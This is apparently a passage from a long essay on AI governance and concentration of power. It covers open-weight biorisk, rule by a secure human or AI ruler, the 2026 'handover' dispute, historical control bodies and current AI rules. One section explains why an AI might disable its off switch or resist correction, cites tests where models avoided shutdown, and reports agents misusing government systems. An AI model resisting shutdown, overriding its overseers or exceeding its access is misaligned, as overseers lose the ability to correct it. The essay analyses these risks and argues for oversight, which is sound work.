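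The case for restriction is stronger in biology. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic worried that capable models could soon help somebody turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. COVID-19 showed how slow defence can be. Regulators approved the first vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, but about four in ten people worldwide had not had a dose by the end of 2021. The speed of an attack is still a forecast, because nobody has yet caused a pandemic with the help of AI, and making a virus takes laboratory skill as well as instructions.

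A lead of a few months is of little use if the defences take years to build. A restriction on biological capabilities would have to last much longer and cover open models everywhere, because nobody can withdraw weights after releasing them. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than a ban on open models, and accepts that this would need China's cooperation. Governments can start on better ventilation and vaccine factories without waiting for the tests, and these would also help against natural pandemics.

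None of this requires a single project. A rule about who may use a dangerous capability can apply to ten companies just as it can to one, although it is harder to enforce with ten.

### Is safety an excuse for concentration?

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but he objects that a few private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can do research at the frontier, which he calls a "permissioned frontier". His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company was wrong to assume the decision was its to make.

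The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of warning about open models to protect its business from cheaper competition. Amodei denies this and points out that he opposes a ban on Chinese open models, even though a ban would shield American companies from competition. Although outsiders cannot observe his motives, they can check whether a proposed rule would reduce a specific danger and whether it would burden small competitors more than necessary. In its July statement, Anthropic welcomes proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, from testing.

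Konwinski argues that "safety is error correction." Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, whereas universities now have almost no access to the most advanced AI systems. This is a good reason to let many more researchers study frontier models. It is a weaker reason to publish the weights of a model that could help start a pandemic, because airlines could learn from each crash and ground the aircraft, but no one can recall weights once they are published.

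He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a "research commons" with enough computing power for independent scientists to work at the frontier. He admits it would not match the largest companies' budgets, so it probably could not stop one of them from pulling far ahead. It could still train people who understand what the companies are doing and do not depend on them for a job. If it worked with the most dangerous models, somebody would have to decide which scientists to admit, and rejected applicants would need a way to appeal.

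## Could a secure ruler or an AI be trusted with power that nobody can revoke?

Checks on AI projects would matter less if we could expect whoever ended up in control to use the power well. Some people hope that a person with an obedient superintelligence would do so, and others hope that the superintelligence itself would.

### Does secure power make people better?

The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Some people who worry about AI now argue almost the reverse, that fully secure power would improve most rulers:

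1. Most people wish others more good than harm.
2. Past rulers did terrible things mainly because they feared rivals, wanted scarce resources or had bad information.
3. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems.
4. Circumstances shape people's character more than we usually think, so centuries of safety would make the ruler kinder.
5. Even slight goodwill would be enough, because making everybody rich would cost the ruler almost nothing.

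Russian nobles who owned serfs exploited them mostly for money and less often out of cruelty, and freeing the serfs would have made many nobles poor. Alexei Larionov, a Soviet regional party chief, promised in 1959 to triple his region's meat deliveries. His officials met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding animals. Production collapsed the next year, and he killed himself. A truthful AI adviser could have warned the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Because it would have no reason to fear him, it might also solve the dictator's dilemma, in which people are too afraid of a ruler to tell him the truth.

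One defender of a single ruler estimates a 90 to 99% chance of a good or very good outcome and a 1 to 10% chance that the ruler turns out to be truly horrible. The same person calls all this too uncertain to risk the future on and would rather slow AI down. The main argument for a single ruler is that giving many people an AI capable of taking over the world would be worse.

A secure ruler could be better or worse than extinction, depending on where in the 1 to 10% range the share of horrible rulers falls. Suppose a free future is worth 1, extinction 0, a future under a decent ruler 0.9 and one under a horrible ruler −10. If 1% of possible rulers are horrible, the average future under a secure ruler is worth about 0.79. If 10% are, it is worth about −0.19, which is worse than extinction.

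### The two reigns of Leopold II

Critics point out that the same ruler can treat two groups of subjects very differently. King Leopold II reigned in Belgium under a constitution and a parliament. From 1885 he also owned the Congo Free State, where he answered to nobody. His agents forced people there to collect rubber and killed or mutilated many who resisted. Millions probably died, though estimates vary widely.

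Defenders reply that Leopold wanted the rubber money, which a ruler with superintelligence would not need. But a ruler who needs nothing from his subjects has less reason to keep them alive. American settlers mostly had no use for Native Americans' labour, and drove them off their land. The defenders answer that land was scarce, whereas this ruler could have whole galaxies. Such abundance would remove one motive for cruelty but leave others, such as ideology. He might want to convert everyone to his religion, or prefer new creatures of his own design to existing people.

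Leopold's case doesn't show which difference mattered most, since the Congo offered him both more power and more profit. The Belgian parliament took the colony from him in 1908 after an international campaign, but no parliament could take power from a ruler with uncontested superintelligence.

The critics also doubt that the ruler would want honest advice. Rulers have often preferred yes-men, and he could order his AI to be one. The defenders think he would be embarrassed to give that order and would remember giving it. But he might not see his request as asking for flattery. A devout ruler, for example, could ask for an adviser that shared his faith and regard its agreement as wisdom. The people who trained the AI would also influence him, because his conclusions would probably depend on which philosophy's questions it kept raising.

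Physical safety doesn't guarantee moral growth. Many wealthy people are already safe and still worry about what others think of them. People often reconsider their values because something has gone wrong, and a ruler with irrevocable power could shield himself from anything unpleasant. Few parents would expect a three-year-old who never had to face anything unwanted to grow into a considerate adult.

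### What experiments on power have found

Psychologists and economists have tested small versions of these claims. In the dictator game, one person divides some money with a stranger who cannot refuse the offer. In a 2011 review of more than a hundred such experiments, Christoph Engel found that people gave away 28% on average and 36% gave nothing. This fits the first premise fairly well, since most people shared something with a stranger who had no power over them.

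But the result depends on which options people have. In an experiment by the economist John List, 71% of players gave something when they could only give, but only about 10% did when they could also take up to $5 from the other person. A ruler could also take, with no such limit. On the other hand, players in these games lose a dollar for every dollar they give, while the defenders expect their ruler to give up almost nothing by being generous.

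In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders choose how to pay themselves and their followers. Some options raised the leader's pay but reduced the group's total. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers or more discretion. In a second experiment, with 240 people, the more honest leaders behaved better at first, but power still corrupted them.

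Other results are more favourable to secure power. Jon Maner and Nicole Mead (2010) found in five experiments that most leaders served their group's goals. Leaders who wanted to dominate others sabotaged the group, by hiding information or excluding a skilled member, but only when they might lose their position. This is good evidence that insecurity makes some leaders worse. Yet the same leaders stopped sabotaging their group when it was competing against another group, and a world ruler would have no rival group to compete against.

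Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power can bring out existing differences in character. They let people take points from a shared pool that would run out if everyone took too many. People who had just written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points each. Among those who had written about a time when they had power, people who cared a lot about being moral took about 5.5, and people who cared less took about 7.5. If power mostly amplifies character in this way, it matters a great deal who gets it.

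Some of the best-known findings in this field are unreliable. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Of those who had been thinking about having power, 33% drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to others, compared with 12% of those who had been thinking about lacking it. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. A later attempt to repeat the experiment at about twenty universities found no clear effect.

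None of these experiments gives anyone close to absolute power. They last an hour or so, the stakes are a few dollars, and the participants know somebody is watching. They offer some support for the claim that insecurity makes leaders worse, but no evidence that security keeps improving them for centuries.

### Who would get there?

The defenders accept that cruel people are more common among the powerful than in the general population. If 1% of people would make horrible rulers, and these people are ten times as likely as others to end up in control, the chance of a horrible ruler is about 9%, near the top of the defenders' range.

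They also accept that a small group would be safer than one person. If five people each have an independent 9% chance of being horrible, and the AI obeys only a majority of them, the chance that most of them are horrible is about 0.6%. But this works only if no member can expel the others or choose their replacements, and if the AI refuses orders from any single member, including one who controls the building where it runs.

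Even a well-meaning ruler could make a serious moral mistake, such as creating billions of AI systems without recognising that they can suffer. The defenders hope he would notice eventually. They are mainly thinking about where such a ruler would end up after a very long time, and they concede that the early period might be rough. But if that period lasted eighty years, many people would spend their whole lives in it, with no way to shorten it.

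### The case for rule by an AI

An AI ruler might avoid several of these problems. It would not age, so there would be no struggle over succession. Its designers could choose its character instead of accepting that of whoever won a struggle for power, and they could test it on thousands of difficult cases before it ruled. It might also make better decisions.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, writes that supporters of handing control to AI think it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse once AI can prevent disasters and cure diseases better than any person. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

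One advantage driverless cars have over an AI government is that they make an enormous number of journeys, so people can count the crashes. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show in this way that an AI government had less than a 0.1% chance per year of making a catastrophic decision, we would need about 3,000 years without one. Simulations could provide more trials, but they would be informative only if the AI behaved in them as it would in office.

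The other advantage is that regulators can take the cars off the road. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits that month. The statistics that persuade people to trust such cars come from a system in which regulators can still suspend permits.

In a bolder version of the proposal, quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander would let a "godlike AI" choose its own direction and humanity's once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish this, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play. These are separate questions, since an AI could be proven benevolent without people having agreed to its rule, or win a worldwide vote without being benevolent.

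### Could people tell whether it ruled well?

Rost's argument that the checks on a superintelligent authority would weaken together depends on distinguishing opaque decisions from incomprehensible ones. A decision is opaque if people lack the tools or the permission to see the reasoning behind it. For example, American courts have used COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, although its maker keeps the method secret. The maker could, in principle, solve that problem by publishing the method. A decision is incomprehensible if people could see every step and still not follow it. Rost expects a superintelligence's decisions to be incomprehensible as a rule, because an AI that used only reasoning people could follow would lose much of the advantage that was the reason for putting it in charge.

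People often obey authorities they don't understand. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if following its instructions helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Patients who know nothing about surgery can trust a surgeon on this basis if her patients usually recover. Rost considers this the most promising way to justify rule by AI, but it works only if people can judge the AI's record for themselves.

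If an AI government reported that it had prevented three wars, people would need to know what would have happened without the AI to check the claim, which is already hard to establish with human governments. The AI would also understand the measures of success better than anybody else and could influence them. If it raised reported happiness by changing what people expected from life, somebody would have to decide whether that was an improvement. In the worst case, only the AI could judge whether the measures still reflected what people cared about.

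Even an excellent record would not settle who should be in charge, because knowing best doesn't by itself give anybody the right to command. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that it does. For example, a doctor may know that you should stop smoking, but she has no right to force you to stop.

Rost acknowledges the obvious objection that a being defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail standards that require human understanding. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. Central banks largely meet the accountability standard, for instance, while secret sentencing software does badly on legitimacy. The standards can therefore distinguish between human institutions, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. Someone who cares only about results will reject the requirement that people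 be able to follow the reasoning. They will still need a way to find out what the results are, and that part of Rost's argument does not depend on any democratic ideal.

### The dispute of November 2026

These questions became a public quarrel on 25 November 2026, when Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions, an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and Amodei's past remarks. In February, Amodei had told the New York Times that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

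Rival executives had been attacking the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he said he would reject even if autocracy were more efficient. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times,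 2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

His main defence was that Axios had confused an AI that governs society with an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is reasonable and makes most of his earlier remarks easier to reconcile with his reply. But many tasks lie in between. An AI that allocates one hospital's beds is completing a task, but if it allocates every hospital's budget, it is making health policy.

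Rost describes how an authority with narrow powers could grow into a general one. Legislatures might see how well the AI did its first job and vote to give it more, so that each step was democratic but nobody had chosen the overall result. In a crisis, the AI might exceed its powers, do well, and get approval afterwards. And because problems overlap, an AI in charge of preventing pandemics could find good reasons to manage farming and travel too. Whether the AI still has only a limited task depends less on what the task is called than on whether people could take it back, and they can't if nobody else remembers how to do the work.

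It is unclear how many people want to hand control to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports it, but this is one person's estimate, not a survey. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, speaks of a "silent consensus" in the industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that people share it because they think AI control is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

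In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks most company leaders know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan. The only alternative he knows of that is no worse is not building superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would address the source of the problem Rost describes, since people could still assess an AI that was not too far ahead of them. They would work only if every leading developer kept to them.

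### When an AI has reasons to protect itself

An AI might also keep power that nobody gave it, by resisting attempts to correct it. It could do this without a fear of death or a survival instinct, because almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve if whoever has the goal continues to exist.

Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running and a 10% chance if somebody switches it off. If the chance of being switched off is 20%, its overall chance of success is 74%. Disabling the off switch would raise this to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the goal is to cure cancer or to make paperclips, so we cannot rely on a good goal to prevent an AI from disabling its off switch.

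A simple count gives a similar result. Imagine that switching the AI off leads to one possible future, while leaving it on lets it reach any of 99 others. If we know nothing about which future the AI's goal ranks highest, there is a 99% chance that it is one of the 99. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that the best strategy for most goals tends to involve gaining and keeping power, a result Rost cites. The theorem depends on particular assumptions and describes ideal planners, so it doesn't show that any existing system will behave this way. In tests, some models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced, though how often varies greatly between models and situations.

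An AI protecting humanity would have an especially persuasive reason to resist its overseers. If it was guarding against engineered pandemics and they wanted to pause it, it could calculate that a pause would put billions of lives at risk. Hobbes gave his sovereign much the same argument for refusing to step down. The argument is sometimes correct, but an AI with mistaken values or bad information could make it just as sincerely.

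Uncertainty can give an AI a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that wants what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose its plan would do either 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm, and it thinks there is an 80% chance that the plan is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 on average. If the robot defers to a person who never makes mistakes, the person blocks the plan whenever it is harmful, and the average rises to 0.8. If the person judges wrongly 10% of the time, the average is 0.7, so the robot should still defer. It should stop deferring only when the person's error rate exceeds 20%, the chance that the plan is harmful.

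This is a weak safeguard against a confident AI. If the AI is 99% sure of its plan, it will defer only to people who are wrong less than 1% of the time. An AI whose training went wrong might also be very sure of the wrong thing.

### The asymmetry argument for oversight

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a different approach. It asks the models to give a very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, even when they are confident in their own reasoning. The central argument is an asymmetry:

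| | The AI accepts correction | The AI resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Its values are good** | People occasionally stop it from doing something useful | It does slightly more good |
| **Its values are bad** | People can notice and repair the fault | The harm may be severe and permanent |

Suppose wrongly correcting a good AI does 1 unit of harm, and a bad AI that nobody can correct does 1,000. If oversight catches every bad AI, it is worthwhile when the chance of bad values is above about 0.1%. If it catches only half of them, the threshold is about 0.2%. Nobody can currently show that an AI's chance of having bad values is below these thresholds, so the argument for oversight is strong for present systems. An AI with good values could accept this argument too, because it would know that its overseers cannot yet distinguish it from an AI with bad values.

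However, the argument assumes that correction does little harm. Switching off an AI that ran a country's electricity grid could kill people if no one else could operate it. The country can prevent this by having trained staff and a backup system in place before it depends on the AI. Otherwise, the harm from removing the AI will grow until it becomes a reason never to do so. The calculation also leaves out the AI's own interests. If some AI systems matter morally, shutting down or retraining a good one may wrong it, and the loss would then be greater than 1.

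Overseers also have to be able to find the faults. People who cannot understand an AI's decisions may approve bad ones and correct good ones almost at random. Rost adds that a superintelligence which accepts correction is accepting limits it could overcome. Either it values those limits, which means somebody has already solved the alignment problem, or its designers have found restraints that no intelligence can break. He leaves open a third possibility, that the AI would accept correction because it needs people's trust to govern well. But this reason would weaken once the AI could govern without their trust, as it would for a human ruler who no longer needed supporters.

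The asymmetry is least convincing when the overseers are the danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI has bad values and a 10% chance that its overseers would use a fully obedient AI to seize power. If both outcomes are equally bad, an AI that always obeys is more dangerous than one that follows its own judgement. People who study AI-enabled coups worry about this situation.

An AI could, however, refuse to take part in a coup and still let people switch it off. Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes roughly this approach. It forbids Claude to help anybody, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power on an extreme scale. If Claude has strong evidence that its normal overseers have been replaced or are guilty of extreme misconduct, it should stop helping, but it should not use deception or sabotage, escape, or resist being shut down.

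This kind of refusal protects well against an AI that wrongly concludes its overseers are criminals, since the worst it will do is stop working. It protects less well against overseers who really are criminals, because they could retrain the model until it obeyed or use a different one. An AI that accepts retraining cannot prevent this, so somebody else needs to check the people who control the training.

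## Can control over survival be strong and still answerable?

We can ask four questions about the people who control an AI's training, or about any other body with control over something on which survival depends:

1. Who can see what the controller does?
2. Who can stop it?
3. When does its power end?
4. What happens if the wrong people capture it?

The WHO committee on smallpox does fairly well on most of these questions, largely because it has little power. WHO inspects both repositories, and the World Health Assembly can overrule the committee. Anyone who captured the committee would gain some influence over research but would not possess the virus. Good answers are harder to find for a body strong enough to restrain a government.

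### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed a UN atomic energy authority that would own all the world's uranium and run every dangerous stage of production itself. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the consultants thought inspections alone could not stop countries from building bombs. Countries would be allowed to keep ordinary power stations, under licence and inspection.

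The consultants also proposed to guard against capture by spreading the authority's plants across several countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the authority collapsed. This would have prevented a monopoly, but it would also have left several rivals able to build bombs quickly. The plan relied on giving countries "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a weapon, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is technically impossible.

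Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, made it tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could not have stopped the authority, because America's allies dominated the UN. The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared this to asking the Soviets to show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to go on playing.

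The Soviet counterproposal had the opposite fault. It called for all atomic bombs to be destroyed within three months, at a time when only the United States had any, and left each country to punish its own violators. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect vetoed it.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb, a problem that any inspection scheme may face.

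### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, is much weaker than the body the Baruch Plan proposed. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts today's nuclear safeguards as part of the plan's legacy. IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. If they find a violation, the agency's board of 35 governments can report it to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. The agency is therefore much better able to detect violations than to stop them.

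The International Atomic Energy Agency's record is mixed. In the 1980s its inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed this, the agency drew up stronger rules that let inspectors visit undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept the rules. In 1992 inspectors found that samples from North Korea did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea later expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled its six bombs and let the agency verify that it had done so.

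In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran soon suspended cooperation with the agency. The inspectors lost much of their access just when outsiders most wanted to know what Iran was doing.

John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The agency deserves only part of the credit, because American promises of protection and the cost of a bomb also discouraged countries from building one. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology. That seems right for nuclear weapons. But a system that failed to stop one country, as this one failed to stop North Korea, would be a failure if the technology allowed any single country to destroy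 everyone.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar system for AI, in which governments would find existing AI chips and bring them under monitoring in stages. Members would have to agree on an order that did not expose one side first. Inspectors would also need access to far more businesses, because private companies build most AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology.

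### Several keys instead of one

Inspectors often learn more than they need to. Structured transparency lets people learn a particular fact without learning much else. For example, a sniffer dog at an airport can detect explosives in a suitcase without revealing what else is inside.

In 2010 the FBI was looking for two bank robbers in the American Southwest. It obtained lists of the phones that had been near each robbery, more than 150,000 in total, and looked for numbers that appeared on several lists. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum later designed a way to run the same search on encrypted lists. Several agencies each hold a key, and the software reveals only the numbers that appear on every list. If one agency refuses to take part, nobody can run the search.

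Laboratories can use the same idea to guard against engineered viruses. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a machine to make their own. SecureDNA, a non-profit, already helps such companies compare encrypted orders with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences. The encryption keeps customers' research private and avoids giving attackers a guide.

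Requiring several parties to consent is of little use if they all do so routinely. America's secret surveillance court approved more than 33,900 government applications between 1979 and 2012 and rejected 11. These figures understate the court's scrutiny, since its presiding judge reported that it had required substantive changes to about 24% of applications during three months of 2013. But the court had also approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The public learned this only when Edward Snowden leaked the order in 2013, and Congress ended the programme two years later. Requiring the judges' consent restrained individual searches, but outsiders could correct the court's reading of the law only after the leak.

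Encryption also protects people only while nobody has an unencrypted copy of the data. A captured police force could not use the other agencies' keys, but it could try to collect the phone records again on its own.

### Intelsat's interim agreement

Roman dictators had to step down after six months, but an international body may have no obvious successor when its term ends. The founders of Intelsat, the satellite consortium, dealt with this by agreeing to negotiate again. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States got a quick agreement on favourable terms in 1964 in return for promising to help replace it later.

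The American share of the votes could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days about matters such as budgets or launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for ever.

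Members began to negotiate the new terms in 1969. The terms capped the American vote at 40% and made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems. That option gave them some protection if one country came to dominate Intelsat. By 1979 Intelsat had taken over its own management from COMSAT, an American company.

American interests explain much of this success. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and foreign governments had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. The interim terms stayed in force until 1973, so delay would have helped the United States if it had wanted to keep its majority. A stricter agreement would end a controller's powers if the talks failed, but that could leave a dangerous technology unguarded.

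Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws on Intelsat, a satellite operator, in proposing a project that would have a monopoly on AGI. The design is meant to avoid locking in major decisions and to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. But a promise to renegotiate would be harder to enforce against such a project than against a satellite operator.

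### Are central banks a good model?

Many democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates, because politicians may want to cut them before an election and let inflation rise afterwards. The government usually sets the goal or writes it into law, the bank chooses how to meet it, and politicians and the public judge the results.

The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Growth was no worse where central banks were more independent. This is good evidence that experts can do well without daily political control, but it does not prove that independence caused the low inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued that countries with a strong financial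 industry opposed to inflation tend to have both independent central banks and low inflation. A 1992 study found that in developing countries, a central bank's legal independence had little connection with inflation, but inflation was higher where governments frequently replaced the bank's governor.

British law is fairly clear about who can stop the Bank of England. If inflation misses its 2% target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in a public letter. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can give the Bank orders, but these lapse after 28 days unless both houses of parliament approve them, and after three months even if they do. When inflation passed 11% in 2022, the governor wrote the required letters and remained in office.

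The power to dismiss experts can also be used to capture them. President Erdoğan of Turkey, who wanted lower interest rates, replaced three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. A survival agency might be safer if the head of government could remove its leaders only with the legislature's agreement.

The analogy has a more serious limit, because everyone can see inflation figures each month but a survival agency's success may look like nothing happening. Suppose a good agency would reduce the risk of disaster to 0.1% a year and a bad one would leave it at 1%. The chance of fifty years without a disaster would be 95% with the good agency and 61% with the bad one, so voters could learn little about their agency from even fifty quiet years. They would have to judge it by drills, inspections and near misses, and the agency would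 have to let outsiders examine these.

### Protection without a central ruler

Some forms of protection give nobody much power over anyone else, so it would matter less if someone captured them. Switzerland has shelter places for roughly its whole population, spread over about 370,000 shelters. A hostile government could lock the public shelters but would struggle to lock all the private ones. Stockpiles of food, masks and vaccines are similar.

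Neglect is the usual problem with emergency stockpiles. The US national stockpile released about 85 million high-grade masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. Local stocks would reduce dependence on the national one, but local governments cut budgets too. Published inventories and regular tests would let voters see whether the supplies still existed.

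Software repair depends on many people being able to find a fault. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. Because he could examine the software himself, he was able to trace the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems use. But somebody had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the program's volunteer maintainer to plant the back door. A dispersed system can therefore contain small parts that are easy to capture. It was also partly luck that Freund investigated before the new version spread widely.

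### What AI rules allow in December 2026

Current AI rules let outsiders see more than they can stop.

| Rule | What outsiders can see | What outsiders can stop |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks; the state gets reports of critical incidents within 15 days | Nothing directly, though the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks; the state gets incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing directly, though fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
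| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar disclosures, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Nothing directly |
| White House commitment, September 2026 | Very little, because auditors report to company boards | Nothing |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Nothing |
| Three bills in Congress, none yet law | Government staff or independent organisations would test models | The government could block dangerous models |

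The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the states' approach and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But California publishes only an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents companies report. The state does protect whistleblowers, who may notice problems their employer has not reported.

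The Paris Call covers a wider geographic area, with six countries and ten companies as signatories. But The Next Web reported that it has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards in place by the end of January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. No date is set for the auditors to finish.

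In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), James Görgen objects that under the commitment no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company. This leaves the signatories to act on bad findings about themselves. A company that hires its own auditor may also avoid a demanding one. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Congress later created a board to inspect auditors. AI auditors will need a similar board if the public is to rely on them.

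How well companies kept earlier promises gives some idea of what to expect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on pledges the companies made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52% overall and only 17% for securing model weights. The scores rely on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they said.

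Outsiders have already found incidents that companies missed. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents accessed the websites of two US government bodies without OpenAI noticing, and that the independent laboratory Transluce discovered it. In October, after Anthropic reported that its models had misused government systems, the White House's AI task force made incident reports compulsory. The task force's statement named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risks as part of a 120-day programme of work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

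The government is hard to check while its framework for vetting AI models stays unpublished. Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details. Secrecy about a particular test may be sensible, because a developer could train a model to pass it, but withholding the whole framework makes it much harder for anyone to notice if officials favour one company.

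Congress could provide a clearer power to stop releases. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department:

- The **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The **FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards but would still let the government block dangerous models.
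- The **SAFE AI Act** would put government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use, and would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

Under the last of these, a captured Commerce Department could do great harm by blocking a rival of the president's favoured company or approving a dangerous model that the government wanted. All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, giving the public a second set of officials to turn to. By contrast, an earlier Senate draft would have let Washington block models but would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Courts and legislatures would also need the expertise to challenge the regulator. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their most capable systems with several stakeholders, which could help.

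Anthropic circulated a draft bill that could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

### Do checks make a controller too slow?

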